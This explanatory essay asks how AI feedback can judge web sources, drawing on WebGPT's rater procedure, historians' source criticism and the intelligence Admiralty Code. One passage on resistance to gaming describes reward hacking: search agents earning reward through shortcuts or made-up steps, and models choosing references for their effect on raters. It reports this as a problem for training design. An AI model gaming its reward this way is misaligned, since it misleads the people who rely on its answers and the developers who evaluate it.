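# Grading Web Sources for AI Feedback with Methods from History and Intelligence

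## Why training an AI on web answers requires judging sources

Many AI models answer questions by searching the web, reading some of the results and writing an answer that cites them. Developers train these models partly on judgments of their answers. A person or a second AI model judges how good an answer and the pages it cites are, and the training then favors answers like those that did well. The judge therefore has to decide whether to believe the pages. Historians and intelligence agencies developed procedures for making that decision long before language models existed. Historians test where a document comes from and then test what it says. Intelligence agencies grade a source with a letter and its information with a number. How much either procedure could help in training an AI depends on how the training uses the judgments.

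Models that search the web are now ordinary consumer products. Google's chief executive, Pichai, says in *I/O 2026* (2026) that AI Overviews, the AI-written answers in Google's search results, have over 2.5 billion monthly users. OpenAI reports on its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page that ChatGPT search averaged about 185.6 million monthly users in the European Union over the six months to 30 September 2026. Few readers check the original pages. According to The Decoder's report on the Reuters Institute's 2026 news survey, 4 percent of people often or always click through to original sources from chatbots, compared with 19 percent from search engines, partly because fewer people use chatbots for news.

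### Feedback, reward models and the preference formula

Developers can use judgments of a model's outputs to train it. These judgments come from people in human feedback and from another model in AI feedback. The rater is the person or model that makes the judgments.

Human raters usually give feedback by comparing responses. In *Comparison Labeling Instructions* (Lambert, 2023), raters read a prompt and two chatbot responses, then marked on a scale from 1 to 8 which was more helpful, defined as "whatever answer you personally find more useful". This definition doesn't mention sources, which hardly matters for a request such as a birthday poem but is a significant omission for a question about drug doses.

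People are too slow to judge every answer a model writes during training, so developers collect thousands of human comparisons between answers and train a reward model on them. The reward model takes a question and an answer and outputs a single numerical score. The developers then train the answering model to raise that score.

To get from "the rater preferred A" to a number, they need a formula that connects scores with choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, which the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) derives in two steps. Give each answer a positive strength p, and let the probability that a rater prefers A to B be A's share of the combined strength, p_A / (p_A + p_B). Then write each strength as e raised to the power of a score s. The result is

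P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the difference in scores. Chess ratings work similarly, with the gap between two players' ratings used to predict who wins. Equal scores give a probability of 50 percent. A one-point lead gives about 73 percent, a two-point lead 88 percent and a three-point lead 95 percent.

Training the reward model means adjusting its scores until these probabilities fit the raters' choices. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's choice. If the model scores A one point above B, the penalty is 0.31 when the rater picks A and 1.31 when the rater picks B. In the second case, the adjustment moves the two scores closer together.

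The formula uses only the difference between scores. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) proves that adding ten points to every answer to a given question changes no probability. Scores therefore have no fixed zero, so when two answers both rest on worthless pages, the reward model still ranks them, and training still favors the higher-ranked one. According to *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026), giving each answer a single score also limits the formula to transitive preferences, in which a rater who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Raters who put sources first in one comparison and clarity first in the next can easily break that pattern, and the reward model will then fit some compromise.

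### WebGPT's comparison procedure

*WebGPT* (2021) is an early and unusually detailed account of raters judging web sources. Today's models are far stronger than the one it describes, but the procedure is still worth going through. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model of the time, to use a text-only browser. The model could search Bing, follow links and quote passages, and it then wrote its answer from those passages. Nearly all the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

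WebGPT first learned to imitate about 6,000 examples of people using the browser. The team then collected about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers and trained a reward model on most of them. The best version of WebGPT wrote 64 answers to each question and kept the one that the reward model scored highest. Raters preferred those answers 56 percent of the time over answers written by the human demonstrators.

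Fifty-six contractors did this work, and most had at least an undergraduate degree. A comparison took around ten minutes, so the whole set took roughly 3,600 hours.

The rater first read the question. If it made no sense or deserved no answer, the rater flagged it and ended the comparison. Otherwise, the rater read the first answer and its references, and judged the trustworthiness of each reference the answer relied on before going through the answer claim by claim. For each claim, the rater marked how much support it had and whether it was relevant to the question. After doing the same for the second answer, the rater compared the two on how much unsupported and irrelevant information they contained, how useful the information was at each level of support, and how coherent they were. Finally, the rater gave an overall verdict on usefulness, on a five-point scale from A being much better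 to B being much better.

The contractors had a rough order of priorities for reaching that verdict. Unsupported information mattered most, followed by whether the answer addressed the core question, then whether it offered further helpful information, then coherence and citation errors. Irrelevant material mattered least, except in extreme cases.

For most of the project, raters had to complete every step of the procedure on only a tenth of the comparisons. On the rest, they had to give only a final verdict. The final verdict was the only rating used in training.

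### Why raters checked support and did no research of their own

The contractors had to judge whether an answer's claims were supported, but they did not have to find out whether the answer was true. Nakano and colleagues defined a supported claim as one that had a reliable reference or was common knowledge.

Their main reason was that it is hard to check whether a claim is true. A claim can be technical, vague or partly a matter of opinion, and a contractor with a search engine and ten minutes will often fail to settle it. Comparing a claim with a quoted passage is much easier. It is also easier to write instructions for this comparison that different people will follow in the same way, so they expected raters to agree more often and the training data to contain less noise. Readers could also benefit, since anyone can follow the references.

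To compare WebGPT with the top-voted Reddit answers, which seldom cite anything, Nakano and colleagues removed WebGPT's references and hired new contractors, telling them to look up any claim that was not obvious to them. These raters preferred WebGPT's answers 69 percent of the time. The team nevertheless put more weight on the comparison with human demonstrators, partly because checking facts without references often takes expertise, even with a search engine.

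Checking support moves the problem of trust to another place without removing it. The word "reliable" sits inside the definition of support, so a rater cannot finish the check without an opinion of the source. One of WebGPT's failures, which the team picked out to illustrate the point, shows what can happen. For a question about whether dreaming and wishing lead to success, the model answered that the power of thought can make a wish come true. It had a habit of quoting highly unreliable pages on questions of this kind, which came from a test built around popular misconceptions. An answer like that can match its reference perfectly. (WebGPT still did better than GPT-3 on the same test, and the team gave some of the credit to Bing's filtering and to their own instruction to prefer reliable sources.)

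When OpenAI announced WebGPT, it asked "What makes a source reliable?" and which claims are obvious enough to need no support. The team had used its own judgment to answer both questions, and said it did not expect everyone to agree with its rules for rating trustworthiness. Nakano and colleagues wrote that the field needed research across disciplines into criteria that are "both practical and epistemically sound".

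Newer systems use AI raters for much of the checking. *Deep Research* (2025), a survey of models that investigate a question through many searches, describes two common ways to compute a reward. A fixed rule can check, for example, whether the answer matches a known correct one, or an AI judge can score the answer on criteria like accuracy, completeness and citation quality. In *DR Tulu* (2025), for instance, a judge model compares each claim with the snippets it cites and gives it 1 for full support, 0.5 for partial support and 0 for none. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) has a similar three-level scale, on which a claim counts as fully supported when most of its content comes from the snippet. Neither scale accounts for who published the snippet, so a sentence copied faithfully from an anonymous forum post can earn the same full mark as one copied from a census table. WebGPT's raters had a step in which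 they could distinguish between those two sources.

### What an agreement rate of 73 percent implies

To see how well the contractors followed the procedure, the WebGPT researchers completed around 100 comparisons themselves and had every contractor do the same ones. Two contractors agreed 73 percent of the time. A researcher and a contractor agreed 74 percent of the time. When one person called a tie and the other picked a side, the pair counted as half an agreement, which amounts to treating a tie as a coin toss. (The 73 percent that goes with a one-point lead in the preference formula is a separate figure, and the match is a coincidence.)

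How good is 73 percent? Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so it lies about halfway between guessing and perfect agreement. A small calculation gives a better feel for it. Suppose every comparison has a right answer and each rater finds it with probability q, independently of the other. Two raters agree when both are right, which has probability q², or when both are wrong, which has probability (1−q)². Setting

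q² + (1−q)² = 0.73

gives q ≈ 0.84. On this reading a contractor picked the wrong answer in about one comparison out of six. The same reasoning puts the researchers, who had designed the task, at about 0.85. If that is anywhere near right, the trouble lay more in the task than in the people doing it.

The calculation rests on several assumptions, some of them doubtful. It assumes that one answer is better, though two answers may be good in different ways. It also assumes that all raters are equally skilled and all comparisons equally difficult, and it handles ties only by treating them as coin tosses. The most worrying assumption is that raters judge independently, because raters who read the same page can be misled in the same way.

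If the worse answer in a fifth of all comparisons cites a page so polished that every rater picks that answer, the raters agree perfectly on that fifth and are always wrong. Overall agreement can then be 73 percent even if they are right on only about 79 percent of the remaining comparisons, which puts their accuracy over the whole set at 63 percent. That is 21 points lower than at the same agreement rate without such pages.

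The equation has a second solution, q ≈ 0.16, because raters who are wrong five times out of six agree with each other as often as raters who are right five times out of six. Nobody thinks WebGPT's contractors were that inaccurate, but the agreement rate alone can't rule it out.

### Consistency and resistance to gaming

A reward that draws on judgments of sources must, at a minimum, be consistent and hard to game.

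Two measures of consistency are common. Inter-rater agreement is how often different raters give the same item the same judgment, and both WebGPT figures measure this. Test-retest consistency is how closely one rater's judgments of the same item match on two occasions. A rater can do well on one measure and badly on the other. For example, someone with firm but unusual views about which newspapers print falsehoods will give the same grades a month later and still disagree with most other raters.

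Under the preference formula, inconsistent ratings narrow the score gap between a better answer and a worse one. If raters pick the better of two answers 84 percent of the time, the best-fitting scores put it 1.65 points ahead. If they pick it only 60 percent of the time, the lead falls to 0.41. The reward still favors the better answer, but more weakly, and the developers need more comparisons to find the lead reliably. Extra comparisons are expensive for the accuracy they add. In WebGPT, doubling their number raised the reward model's accuracy by about 1.8 percent.

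If 84 percent of raters pick the worse answer because it cites a page that looks official, the formula fits their choices just as well and gives the worse answer the lead of 1.65 points. More comparisons from the same kind of rater will only confirm that lead. These ratings lack validity, the degree to which a rating measures the quality it is supposed to measure. Consistency is easy to achieve if validity does not matter. If raters give every page on a government domain the top grade and every other page the bottom grade, any two of them will always agree, even when a specialist's blog has correctly pointed out an error on a government page.

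Gaming means raising a score without improving the quality it is meant to measure, and a model can do this without intending to. WebGPT kept the highest-scoring of 64 answers, but an answer can score high because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Generating more answers produces more of both kinds. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes a current form of the problem in search agents, models that carry out long web searches on their own. When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, an agent can earn it with shortcuts or made-up steps, and training then reinforces those habits. The WebGPT team worried that a model would choose references for their effect on raters.

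A rating can therefore be valid for the answers raters saw but stop being valid once a model has trained against it. The government-domain rule would fail almost at once, since a model could get top grades by attaching an official page to every answer, even if the page was irrelevant. A looser instruction, such as "use good judgment about sources", may give a model a less fixed target, but it also gives raters more room to disagree.

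## How historians test a source

Until late in the nineteenth century, the advice historians had about testimony was roughly "use good judgment." Langlois and Seignobos (1904) complained in *Introduction to the Study of History*, first published in 1898, that even writers on method reduced the matter to whether an author was trustworthy. Drawing on Ernst Bernheim's *Lehrbuch der historischen Methode* (1889), they replaced that one question with a long list that a student could put to any document. The procedure has changed little since. Howell and Prevenier's modern manual, *From Reliable Sources* (2001), still runs from the genealogy of a document to the competence and trustworthiness of the observer. Utrecht University's guide for history students, *Source Criticism*, has the same two main headings as the 1898 book. External criticism tests who made a document, when and where they made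 it, and whether it is genuine and unaltered. Internal criticism tests what the document says.

Historians have to test their sources because they never see the events they study. Langlois and Seignobos compared the historian to a chemist who knows a series of experiments only from his laboratory boy's reports. Somebody saw something, formed a belief about it and wrote it down, and then other people copied the text, perhaps many times. A mistake at any step can spoil everything after it, so the historian works backward from the document to the event and checks each step.

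### External criticism

Historians start by checking a source's wording, because a copyist's error can look like the author's opinion. If the author's own manuscript survives, they only have to transcribe it accurately. Usually the manuscript has been lost. If a single copy remains, they have to reconstruct the original by conjecture, using their knowledge of common scribal errors, such as skipping a line, writing a syllable twice or dividing words in the wrong place.

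Langlois and Seignobos give an example from the letters of the Roman philosopher Seneca. A sentence about the word "philosophy" made no sense, and scholars supposed that some words had dropped out near the phrase "quidam et" ("certain people also"). The Danish scholar Madvig remembered that old manuscripts ran all their letters together in capitals, and he divided the same letters into "quid amet" ("what it loves"). Nothing was missing from the sentence, which says that philosophy admits by its very name what it loves.

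When several copies of a text survive, the historian compares their mistakes. Scribes working separately would not make the same mistakes in the same places, so copies that share mistakes must have a common ancestor. The historian uses the shared mistakes to draw up a family tree of the copies and work back toward the original. A copy's age is a poor guide to its value, because a sixteenth-century copy of a good eleventh-century manuscript, now lost, is more useful than a careless copy from the twelfth century.

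The historian next tries to establish who wrote the document, when and where. If none of the three can be known, Langlois and Seignobos consider the document "good for nothing". A name on the document creates only a presumption that the named person wrote it. The forger Vrain-Lucas supplied the French mathematician Chasles with letters signed as if by Cleopatra and Mary Magdalene, and Chasles believed they were authentic.

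To check a document's named author or identify an unnamed one, the historian examines its handwriting, language, formulas and facts. Handwriting can rule out an author. Saint Bonaventura, born in 1221, cannot have written a poem that survives in eleventh-century handwriting. Language can expose forgers, who let modern words slip in. Official papers follow set formulas, and a royal charter without those of its supposed period is spurious. The facts in a document help to date it. If the author knows of one event but not of the next one he would surely have mentioned, he probably wrote between the two. The historian then looks for traces of the document elsewhere. If nobody quoted a supposedly early medieval charter before the seventeenth century, and the only scholar who had seen it was a known fraud, the charter is probably modern.

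Even a genuine document can contain other people's work. Copyists moved notes from the margin into the text, and later writers continued medieval chronicles without marking where they took over. Authors also borrowed passages, as the ninth-century chronicler Einhard did from the Roman biographer Suetonius, who lived some seven centuries earlier. Those passages are not evidence about the ninth century. A borrowed passage is as reliable as its source, and the borrower's embellishments have no value as evidence. Historians find borrowings much as they sort manuscripts, by looking for shared wording and mistakes. The same comparison helps them decide whether two sources are independent.

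This work removes false documents and false readings, but it doesn't show that anything in a genuine document is true. For this reason, Langlois and Seignobos were wary of the word "authentic", which refers only to a document's origin but makes people reluctant to doubt its contents. They also warned against suspicion for its own sake, as practiced by the Jesuit scholar Hardouin, who decided that medieval monks had written the works of Vergil and Horace.

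### Valla and the Donation of Constantine

The most famous success of external criticism came long before anyone wrote a manual on it. In the Donation of Constantine, the Roman emperor Constantine gives Pope Sylvester and his successors authority over Rome, Italy and the western provinces. At least ten popes cited the document to support their claims, and almost everyone accepted it from the ninth century to the fifteenth. Lorenzo Valla, an Italian humanist, attacked it in 1440 in a work that Christopher Coleman translated as *The Treatise of Lorenzo Valla on the Donation of Constantine* (1922).

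Valla had an interest in the outcome, because he was secretary to King Alfonso of Aragon, Sicily and Naples, who was then in conflict with the pope over Italian territory. But a learned reader could check most of his clues without trusting him.

Some of them were in the language. Constantine issues his decree together with his "satraps", a title for Persian governors, and Valla had never read of a Roman one. The decree describes the emperor's diadem as a crown of gold and gems, but Valla pointed out that a diadem was a band of cloth. The forger also got the grammar wrong, writing "decernimus quod uti debeant" ("we decree that they should use") where good Latin has "decernimus ut utantur". Valla recognized the clumsier phrase as the way uneducated people wrote in his own day.

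The chronology was worse. Only days after his baptism, Constantine lists Constantinople among the great seats of the Church. The town was still Byzantium then, and later in the same document he announces that he will build a city there and name it after himself. He also describes placing the finished document over Saint Peter's body, which reminded Valla of the notion that Job wrote the Book of Job, including the account of his own death. The closing date has Constantine and a colleague, Gallicanus, both serving as consul for the fourth time, a coincidence Valla found hard to believe.

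Valla also pointed to evidence that should have existed if the gift had been real, but did not. Nobody could name a governor whom Sylvester had appointed. Valla owned gold coins of Constantine, but no one had reported a papal coin from those years. The historian Eutropius, who had seen Constantine himself, wrote that Rome had never given up any territory before a peace treaty made a generation later. He could hardly have written this if the western half of the empire had already gone to the pope.

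Valla also questioned how the text had reached his contemporaries. They knew it from Gratian's *Decretum*, a medieval collection of church law, but he reported that the oldest copies of the *Decretum* lacked it. The person who inserted it had cited a life of Sylvester, and Valla could not find the grant there either.

These clues differ in strength. The matching consulships are only odd, and the missing coins may exist but not have been found yet. The Constantinople passage is enough by itself. One of Valla's jokes fails because he skipped the first step of the method. He ridicules the forger for making the Romans subject to "the Roman church" before Constantine had subjected them to anyone. But the edition of Gratian that Coleman printed alongside the treatise has "Roman glory" there, so Valla was apparently mocking a copyist's error.

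The language that exposed the forgery later helped scholars date it. In his introduction, Coleman lists peculiar usages in the Donation, such as "satraps", that match those of eighth-century Italian documents and, in some cases, those of the papal office itself. They point to the reign of Pope Paul I (757–767).

### Internal criticism

Langlois and Seignobos say that once historians know what an author wrote, they should ask what he meant, whether he believed what he said, and whether he was justified in believing it.

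Historians first work out what a source means, because the meanings of words change. A medieval "soldier", for example, was anyone who collected pay for services, according to the guide from Utrecht University. Authors also joke, exaggerate and write in allegory. Langlois and Seignobos found only one general rule for spotting this, which is to suspect a hidden meaning when the literal one is absurd, obscure or at odds with what the author knew.

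On whether the author believed what he wrote, they dismissed the test most people rely on, which is whether he sounds sincere. An actor or a practiced liar sounds more sincere than an honest person who is unsure. Plenty of precise detail proves nothing either. They asked instead whether the author was in a situation that commonly leads people to misreport:

1. Did he stand to gain something by deceiving the reader?
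2. Did a rule or custom force him to write something untrue, as when official minutes list an absent member as present?
3. Did he favor or dislike a group or a doctrine enough to distort the facts?
4. Was he flattering himself or his group?
5. Was he trying to please his public, or to avoid shocking it?
6. Was he improving the story?

The historian has to answer these questions from the author's point of view. Charles IX of France boasted, falsely, of having organized the Saint Bartholomew's Day massacre, and a modern reader could easily take the boast for a confession. The last question leads to the rule that the historian should be more suspicious of a statement the more artistically satisfying it is, which Langlois and Seignobos themselves called paradoxical.

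An honest author can still be wrong, so they had four more questions about whether he was placed to know:

1. Did a prejudice, or the wording of a question put to him, shape what he reported?
2. Could he see and hear properly, was he paying attention, did he understand what was happening, and how soon did he write it down?
3. Could he have observed the fact but not taken the trouble, like a reporter who writes up a meeting from the program?
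4. Is it something that nobody can observe directly, such as a secret or the total killed in a battle, and if so, what did he base it on?

They thought the delay before writing mattered most. They advised treating memoirs as second-hand documents, even when the author had witnessed the events, because other memories had years to mix with the original one.

Most statements in most documents are second-hand. Even a general describing his own battle is largely repeating what his officers told him. The historian must then ask the same questions about the officers, and about whoever informed them, until he reaches someone who saw the event, though usually he can't trace the account that far. Oral accounts are less reliable than written ones because each teller changes the story and leaves no earlier version to compare it with. Vridar's blog post *How Historians Work Lessons for Historical Jesus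 Scholars* (2012) quotes Howell and Prevenier, who would trust oral sources only as far as historians can check them against "external evidence of another kind", such as archaeology.

Langlois and Seignobos also listed reasons to trust a statement. A statement is more credible if it harms the impression the author wanted to make, if everyone at the time would have caught a lie, or if the author didn't care about the matter. It is also more credible if the fact was too large or lasting to mistake, like the existence of a city, or if it contradicts the author's own expectations, because people seldom report such a thing unless they observed it.

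### Judging one statement at a time

Langlois and Seignobos broke a document into its smallest claims and examined each one separately. An author observes, remembers and writes down each fact separately, and can do it well in one sentence and badly in the next. They thought that sorting authors into good and bad, then believing everything the good ones wrote, was one of the most common errors in their profession. In a record of a sale, they would examine the date, place, seller, buyer, object, price and each condition individually. The clerk may have watched the parties sign but taken their word for the price. WebGPT's contractors, by contrast, had to decide how trustworthy a reference was before they went through the claims it supported.

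When historians judge the statement rather than the person making it, a liar's statement can be better evidence than an honest person's. For example, a drug company with a record of exaggerating its results might report that its new drug damaged some patients' livers in a trial, while an honest pharmacist repeats what she has heard, that the drug is harmless. The company's report is better evidence because the company ran the trial and its usual motives for lying would have led it to hide the damage. The pharmacist's honesty guarantees only that she heard the claim, not that her source was right.

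In *From Unreliable Sources*, an essay on how intelligence services handle testimony, the philosopher Aviezer Tucker treats reliability as the share of the original information that survives being passed on. If information reaches a person with a reliability of 0.5 and that person passes it on with a reliability of 0.9, the result is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. However careful that person is, the result can't be higher than 0.5.

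Langlois and Seignobos cautioned that the rule of trusting statements that damage the author's own side works only when the historian knows what impression the author wanted to make, and on whom. An Athenian who speaks ill of Athenians may be attacking a rival party, and a company may admit a small fault to look candid about a large one.

Even a statement that passes every test is only probably true. The historian labels each statement worthless, suspect, probably true or of unknown value. Only the label "worthless" is final, and it applies when the author could not have had any information about the fact. If only Thucydides reports an event, the historian may write that Thucydides reports it, but needs corroboration from independent observations to say that it happened.

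### The same questions on a web page

Suppose a web page gives advice about a medicine. It names no author and is dated last week. Several of its paragraphs also appear on other sites, and a language model may have written some or all of it. Some of the historian's questions work better on this page than they do in an archive, but others have no answer.

A missing author matters less if the site names its publisher. A reader can then judge the publisher's motives by asking what it sells, whom it wants to please and which claims would cost it money. If the publisher is hidden as well, the reader can't examine any one person's interests or vanity, but can still look for a slant common to all the statements on the page, as Langlois and Seignobos recommended for anonymous traditions.

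A site owner can change a page's text and its displayed date independently. Historians can date a document from its contents, and this method still works on web pages. If a page dated last week discusses a series of drug trials but mentions none after 2019, somebody has probably put a new date on an old text. Archived copies are better evidence, because an outsider made them and they show which sentences changed. However, some pages have no archived copies, and a rater who sees only the current text can't compare versions.

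Web readers can search for a distinctive sentence and often find other copies in seconds, whereas editors of medieval texts spent years comparing manuscripts. It is harder to tell who copied whom because displayed dates are unreliable, but copyists still leave traces, such as a reference to a chart that appears only on the other site. If no original turns up, the passage remains an anonymous statement, however many sites carry it.

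AI writing makes some of these tests harder to apply and others easier. Style becomes weak evidence of authorship, because a language model can write in almost any style. It is unusually easy to tell whether the author was in a position to know. The model didn't examine the patients or attend the trial, so its account of them is second-hand at best, and the reader has to go to whatever source it drew on. There may be no answer to whether the model believed what it wrote, but this matters less than one might expect, since Langlois and Seignobos held that a historian rarely needs to know whether a misstatement was deliberate.

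Language models weaken historians' reasons for confidence more. Historians trusted details that an author mentioned in passing, because he had no motive to invent them. A language model can produce a false street name or dosage without any motive, so the absence of a motive is no longer a safeguard. Historians also trusted surprising claims, but an odd claim from a model need not come from anyone's observation. A statement against interest keeps some of its value if a company stood to lose by publishing it and someone there read the page first.

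### The objection that no general rules hold

Langlois and Seignobos gave ten questions about error and several more about confidence, in addition to their questions about origins. A philosopher might reasonably doubt that these questions amount to a method. Tucker reports Jardine's objection that judging testimony by rules would take a great many rules, some of which would contradict others, and some of which would be local generalizations with obvious exceptions.

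The *Introduction* gives examples of considerations that conflict. A general is better placed than most people to describe his battle, but he also has more reason to be vain about it. Precise detail is suspicious when it is there to decorate a story, but reassuring when the author mentions it in passing. A damaging admission deserves belief unless the author, like Charles IX, was proud of it. Langlois and Seignobos gave no rule for deciding which consideration matters more, and a training reward has to be a number.

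Tucker describes how grading sources by adding up points from a few simple rules can go wrong. In 2014, Pichon and colleagues proposed grading the reliability of tweets by measures such as the author's number of followers, how often the author posted, the profile picture, the stated location and the number of grammatical mistakes. A conspiracy theorist who writes grammatically and has many followers would score well on these measures.

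In *Explanatory Genealogies and Historical Testimony* (2008), Jardine argues that a theory of testimony should do justice to the old maxims rather than discard them, and he credits Seignobos with the first outline of one that does. In this genealogical theory, the historian explains how a statement came to exist by tracing the information from the event to the page. The maxims mark places along the way where information commonly gets lost or altered. The historian therefore doesn't need to rank "he was there" against "he was vain", since both can be good reasons to look further. The historian finds out what the general could see from his position and who told him the rest, then checks whether the doubtful passages are the ones that flatter him.

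It is a good reply, but the maxims list what a historian should find out without giving a way to combine the answers. Two careful people who agree on every answer can therefore still choose different labels. Langlois and Seignobos expected practice to solve this problem. They wrote that after enough documents, all the reasons for trust and distrust would come to mind at once as "a single impression". Experiments on historians reading websites can test this expectation. Tucker is skeptical of such unspoken skill because it offers no way to settle disagreements between professionals.

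If an unsigned page has no archived versions, traceable sources or known publisher, its information can't be traced back any further, and most of its statements can only be labeled "of unknown value".

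## How intelligence agencies grade a report, and how their questions differ from the historian's

Historians can spend pages explaining why they doubt a source, but an intelligence officer has to send a report on quickly, often to someone who will never learn where it came from. During the Second World War, Britain's Naval Intelligence Division devised a shorthand for grading such reports. Ewen Montagu, who served in the division, credited the idea to its director, John Godfrey. The shorthand, now called the Admiralty Code or the NATO System, pairs a letter for the source's reliability with a number for the information's credibility. A report marked B2 comes from a usually reliable source and is probably true.

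The US Army was using the code by 1951. NATO later wrote it into a standardization agreement, STANAG 2511 (2003), and a joint publication, AJP-2.1 (2016).

### The two scales

The labels have hardly changed over the years, but manuals explain them differently. The table below condenses the explanations in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence* (Icard, 2024).

| Grade | Label | Grounds for giving it |
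|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | No doubt about authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a history of complete reliability |
| B | Usually reliable | Minor doubt; valid information most of the time |
| C | Fairly reliable | Doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| D | Not usually reliable | Significant doubt, but some valid information in the past |
| E | Unreliable | No authenticity, trustworthiness or competency; a history of invalid information |
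| F | Cannot be judged | No basis for judging the source |
| 1 | Confirmed | Independent sources confirm it; consistent with other information |
| 2 | Probably true | Unconfirmed; consistent with other information |
| 3 | Possibly true | Unconfirmed; agrees with some other information |
| 4 | Doubtfully true | Unconfirmed; possible, with no other information on the subject |
| 5 | Improbable | Unconfirmed; other information contradicts it |
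| 6 | Cannot be judged | No basis for judging the information |

The definitions in STANAG 2511 are narrower. Its letters depend only on the agency's past experience with the source. An A source is "tried and trusted", an E source "has proved unworthy of any confidence", and an F source is one the agency has never used. An officer can give a report a 1 only if certain that it and the information already on file come from different sources. If the officer can't guarantee this but the earlier reports are good and numerous enough to make the information likely, the report gets a 2. A report gets a 5 if it "positively contradicts" earlier information or departs sharply from the known habits of the person or unit it describes, and a 6 if there are no known habits to compare it with.

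The worst grades are E, for a source that has proved unreliable before, and 5, for information that conflicts with what the agency knows. F and 6 come after them on the scales but mean only that the officer has no basis for a judgment, so an F source may turn out to be the agency's best. A programmer could easily rank F below E by converting the letters to points, with six for A and one for F. A website that opened yesterday would then score lower than one that had invented stories for years.

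### Three web reports, graded

The code works on web pages as well as on spies. The three reports below are invented.

Suppose a local newspaper's website reports that the town's hospital will close its maternity ward in March. The grader first rates the newspaper without considering this story. Its local reporting has mostly held up, with occasional corrections, so it gets a B. The grader then sets aside the newspaper's rating and checks the claim against other information about the ward. The hospital board's minutes mention a shortage of midwives and a review of services, which is consistent with a closure, but nobody else has reported one. The information gets a 2, so the report is graded B2. If a regional broadcaster then runs the story and credits the newspaper, the number stays at 2 because the broadcaster has only repeated the claim. The number would rise to 1 if the broadcaster had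 obtained the board's decision itself, but the newspaper would still be a B.

The next report is a table from a national statistics office that puts one region's unemployment at 52 percent. The office has published such figures for decades with an excellent record, so it gets an A. But the region's rate for the previous quarter was 5.1 percent, the neighboring regions are all near 5, and the number of people claiming benefits has barely moved. The figure gets a 5, which makes the report A5. Somebody probably misplaced a decimal point. The grader shouldn't soften either half of the grade to make them match, because the office's other tables are still worth using even though nobody should quote this figure before checking it.

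In the last report, a website that the grader has never seen before, with no named owner, warns that a popular bicycle helmet cracks in hard frost. The site has no record, good or bad, so it gets an F. A handsome design doesn't raise the grade, and the missing name alone doesn't lower it to E. The number is harder to assign because nobody else seems to have tested the helmet in frost. The definitions in the table give a 4, "doubtfully true", to a possible claim with no other information on the subject, while STANAG 2511 gives a 6 to information with nothing to compare it to. Two careful graders with different manuals would therefore write F4 and F6, and only the F4 casts doubt on the claim. The 6 seems fairer, since a lack of other reports isn't evidence against the claim when nobody else has tested it.

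A month later, a testing laboratory buys its own helmets and finds the same cracks. The warning is now F1, a confirmed statement from an unknown source. The site will have one valid report on record when it publishes its next warning, and the grader might cautiously rate the site C.

### Why officers give two grades

Under STANAG 2511, reliability and credibility "must be considered independently of each other". An older US Army field manual has the same rule. The two grades are kept separate because good sources are sometimes wrong and bad ones are sometimes right, and the reader needs to know when that may have happened. If the grader had given the 52 percent figure a 2 because a respected office published it, the report would have gone out as A2, with no warning that the figure might be wrong.

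Anyone who reads "A2" will take the letter and the number as two reasons to believe the report. If the grader derived the 2 from the A, they are only one reason, and a reader who combines them will be too confident.

Merging the two grades into one loses more information. Suppose an agency gave five points for an A and one for an E, five for a 1 and one for a 5, and then took the average. A5, C3 and E1 would all score 3, though a reader should treat them differently. A reader with an A5 should go back to the source and ask whether there has been a mistake. An E1 is usable as it stands, because independent sources confirm it, but the next report from the same source deserves no trust. A C3 is middling in both respects. A training reward that gave each page one score for "source quality" would hide the same differences.

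The reader still has to decide how to weigh the separate grades. According to *From Unreliable Sources*, Tucker's essay on intelligence testimony, Capet and Revault d'Allonnes complained that the code gives a reader no way to choose between conflicting reports with similar overall grades, such as a B3 and a C2.

The rule requires an officer to judge the two grades separately, but the grades will still be related over many reports. Good sources are mostly right, so even an officer who follows the rule perfectly will write far more A1s than A5s. Matching grades are suspicious when an officer writes almost nothing else, as officers in field exercises have tended to do.

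### Objections to the definitions

Critics of the code object partly to its apparent exactness. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such methods "mask rather than effectively guide subjectivity". They would replace a single all-purpose scheme with flexible guidelines for different situations.

Some of their objections are about vague words. "Usually reliable" could describe a source that is right 60 percent of the time or one that is right 95 percent of the time. The words on the credibility scale are just as vague. Icard cites a study in which officers took "probable" to mean anything from 10 to 99 percent. Two officers can therefore give the same grade and mean different things without readers noticing.

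Analysts mix up two meanings of "reliable". Some use it for how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true, and others for how likely the claim is, given the evidence. Suppose a lookout lights a beacon whenever raiders approach, but also for every fishing fleet. The beacon is perfectly reliable in the first sense, because raiders never arrive without it. But if nineteen fishing fleets pass for every band of raiders, only one beacon in twenty means an attack, so the beacon is very unreliable in the second sense.

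Tucker quotes the philosopher Paul Thagard, who defines this kind of reliability as the share of a person's claims on a topic that turned out to be true. An agency seldom has enough checked claims on one topic to calculate that share. A source that is right only 60 percent of the time can look flawless at first, because it has about a one in five chance of getting its first three reports right (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.22).

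Irwin and Mandel point out that a source's reliability can vary greatly with the kind of information and the circumstances in which the agency obtained it, whatever the source's past record. The newspaper in the maternity-ward example may be very good on hospital boards but poor on drug trials, so no single letter is right for it. The grader could keep a separate letter for each topic, which would be more informative, but each letter would then rest on fewer checked reports. I don't think any wording can remove this trade-off.

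Averaging a source's record also hides how serious each lie was. Tucker notes that one serious deception can destroy a source's credibility even if nearly everything else it reported was true. An adversary can exploit averaging by supplying true but trivial reports until the source has a good grade, then adding a harmful falsehood.

Irwin and Mandel also object that STANAG 2511 doesn't distinguish between primary and secondary sources. The newspaper would get the same B2 whether its reporter was in the room when the board voted or heard about it from a nurse's cousin. The standard's definitions don't cover whether the source was competent to make the judgment it passed on. The definitions in the table do mention competency, but they grade it and honesty with the same letter, so a reader can't tell whether a C source is honest but inexpert or an expert who slants the facts.

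The credibility scale has a different fault: it measures two things with one number. A grade of 1 depends on confirmation by independent sources, while grades 3 to 5 depend on how well the report fits what the agency already believes. Usually the two measures agree, but suppose two agents who have never been in contact both report that a peaceful neighbor is about to attack. The officer grading the reports would have to choose between a 1, because they confirm each other, and a 5, because they contradict everything on file.

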